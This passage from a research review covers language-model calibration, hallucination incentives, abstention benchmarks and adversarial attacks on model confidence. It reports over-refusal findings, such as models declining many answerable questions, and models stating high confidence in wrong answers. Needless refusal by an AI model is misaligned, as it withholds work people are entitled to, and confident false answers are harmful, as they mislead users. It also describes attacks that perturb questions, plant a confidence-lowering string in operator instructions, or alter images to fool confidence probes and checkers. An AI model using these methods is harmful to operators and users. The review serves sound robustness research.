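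Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. If two models have learned the same facts but only one guesses when its confidence is low, that model will score higher on average. Developers who select and train models for such scores will tend to produce models that guess.

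A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - c(1-p)$, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%, and if a wrong answer loses 9 points, only when it is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring because they expect that adding a few tests for false statements would have little effect while all the other tests reward guessing.

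They also prove that some errors arise before any grading, when a model first learns to imitate text. Any language model can serve as a classifier of statements, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Let $\text{err}$ be the rate at which the model generates false statements, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the rate at which the classifier built from it misjudges an equal mix of valid and false ones. Then

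$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration that should be small after this stage of training. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so the middle term is tiny. If the classifier misjudges 30% of statements about birthdays, the model will produce false ones almost 60% of the time.

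No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned. A related result implies that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem does not make false answers inevitable, because a model that always wrote "I don't know" would give none. Such a model would imitate its training text very poorly, however, and so have a large $\delta$. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it should, and the argument about grading applies to this stage. That argument is a plausible account of incentives, but it does not rest on an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect.

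Later training can also damage a model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were badly miscalibrated after training on human preferences. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests, so the models' outputs still contained much of the information needed for calibrated confidence.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns from training similar to that used for P(IK). They trained each of ten small open-weight models to predict how much probability it would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing.

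The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first figure uses confidence stated in words and the second uses confidence reported through a probe.

The researchers then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when the probabilities are evenly split and 1 when one option has all the probability. It does not depend on which option is correct. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the 97% option is correct and 0.01 if another option is.

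On medical topics left out of training, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted its own accuracy, but its predictions correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). It often predicted high accuracy on questions it reliably got wrong. It never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions.

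In arithmetic, by contrast, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the models' predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency more closely. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training questions, the more closely the prediction followed consistency.

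Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned two ways to estimate their confidence. On questions similar to the training data, they had learned which kinds they get wrong, as an outside observer could by watching them. On other questions, they relied on how concentrated their own answers were. This second ability appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects.

Consistency is useful because a capable model is usually right when it strongly favours one answer. But consistency can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a false fact from its training text can favour it as strongly as a true one. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors may be undetectable from within the model.

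An adversarial example can create the same situation on purpose by giving a wrong answer a large lead in the logits. The output is then concentrated, so a prediction based on consistency will be high. Yax and colleagues did not test attacks, but Kalita and Singh's informed attacker did something similar to image classifiers, making some attacked images more stable than clean ones. The models in the 2026 study were small and answered without first reasoning in writing, so larger models might have better ways to check themselves.

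### Calibration of recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to state their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The table shows some of the Brier scores, for which lower is better.

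| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One person with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have made it perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence must have carried information about which answers were right. Some of this information may be easy to provide, since a model can improve its score a lot just by giving low confidence on the unknowable questions and high confidence on the calculations.

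Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Flash-Lite was one of the newest, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always well calibrated.

Later models also differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was presented cleanly and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

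When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6-sol gave five answers a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of them were wrong. It gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and about 22 of those were wrong. Lower confidence was rare and usually justified, but the model made most of its errors at 90% confidence or higher.

### Knowing when to decline

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong guess lowers it but declining to answer does not. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

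Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12% of them wrong. It declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it is still more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious, giving a wrong answer in only 4% of the cases where it doesn't give the right one.

That second measure can make a model look better than it is, because one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. A fair test also has to count needless refusals. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B declined 94% of them and only about 4% of the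 answerable questions, so a model can be cautious without refusing indiscriminately. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, which limits how useful they are.

Whether a model admits ignorance also depends on how it is asked. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether such a concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. This suggests that in some cases a model that accepted a concept could have rejected it if asked whether it existed.

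Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't automatically do better. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't reflect this. Both results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, because training only on problems that have answers never rewards declining to answer. Both studies predate the current models, and the Artificial Analysis scores suggest much improvement since then.

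### Attacks on verbal confidence

None of the tests described so far used questions altered to mislead the model. Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu attacked verbal confidence directly in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with further checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from three datasets, one of them medical.

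The attacks need only the confidence that the model writes. One version deletes each word of the question in turn to measure how much the stated confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms. Another randomly substitutes, swaps or removes words. Both are meant to lower the confidence while roughly preserving the question's meaning.

The synonym attack lowered confidence by an average of 5.8 percentage points and changed 22% of the answers that had been right, while the random changes lowered it by 7.6 points and changed 42%. The next table shows the average confidence before and after the random changes, for four ways of asking.

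| What the prompt asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An answer and a confidence | 84% | 78% |
| Reasoning first, then an answer and a confidence | 92% | 88% |
| A confidence for every step, then for the answer | 70% | 57% |
| Several reasoned answers, with their confidences averaged | 92% | 84% |

Asking the model for its confidence at every step produced the lowest confidence, which also fell the most under attack. Averaging the confidence over several answers didn't make it more stable than using a single reasoned answer.

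The changed answers are more worrying than the lower confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, random changes to the wording altered 22% of GPT-3.5's correct answers when the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence. Its stated confidence fell on 9% of the questions, and its average confidence fell from 94.1% to 93.4%. Most of the altered answers must therefore have come with no drop in confidence.

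Some of these changes may be legitimate, because removing a word can change a question's meaning. The attacks also aimed to lower confidence, which would make a system reject good answers. The results don't show how well an attacker could keep confidence high to get a wrong answer accepted.

Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions at once. They started from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty and kept recombining the most effective strings. An attacker who added such a string to an operator's standing instructions would affect every later user. Across all the attacks, average confidence on users' questions fell by up to 30%. Most of the defences the researchers tried had little effect or made things worse.

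### Confidence on adversarial images

Models that accept images as well as text can also be attacked through the images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images by up to 8/255 per pixel while keeping the model's written answer exactly the same. Like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on image classifiers, their attack lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones.

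Researchers tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about images. They measured confidence in seven ways, including token probabilities, P(IK) and other probes. On clean images, the typical AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. Under attack it was never above 0.09, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones.

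That attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker who doesn't know can treat high confidence as a sign of a right answer, then push high scores down and low scores up. This attack is much weaker, but for the two measures that the researchers tested this way, it still lowered the typical AUROC to between 0.29 and 0.44, worse than the 0.5 expected from chance.

Accepting only confident answers can then do more harm than accepting every answer. In the worst case, a filter that had let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images let through 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on a test set where accepting every answer would have given 50%.

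Training a probe to resist the attack made it less informative on clean images. On one task, the probe trained with the lightest penalty had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The heavier penalty that gave the best result under attack produced AUROCs of 0.629 on clean images and 0.385 under attack. The researchers trained only the probes and kept the model fixed, so retraining the whole model might work better.

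A second model that checks the first one's answers helped as long as the attacker had no access to it. Its average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images designed to fool the first model. The AUROC fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker could also use its gradients.

The attack requires the answering model's gradients and does not transfer between models, so it is mainly a threat to open-weight models. When the researchers made the four models write long answers, probes on two of them kept an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.62 under attack. The researchers did not attack methods that compare the meanings of several sampled answers.

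These results concern confidence read from inside the model, and there is less evidence about the text models produce when given an adversarial image. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes images meant to make models produce confident false descriptions or incoherent text. The attack raises the entropy of the next-token distribution, so an operator who can see the token probabilities might notice it. The paper's tests on proprietary models were qualitative and don't include a rate of confidently stated errors.

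Damaged images have received more attention. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in two models, and its title sums up the result. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred the important objects in pictures with random noise and trained models to state lower confidence as the noise increased. The models' stated confidence then matched their accuracy better on standard tests. Hein and colleagues' CEDA method also trained on random noise, but it left image classifiers almost fully confident on noise that an attacker had adjusted. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' method would therefore need a similar test before anyone relied on it against attacks.
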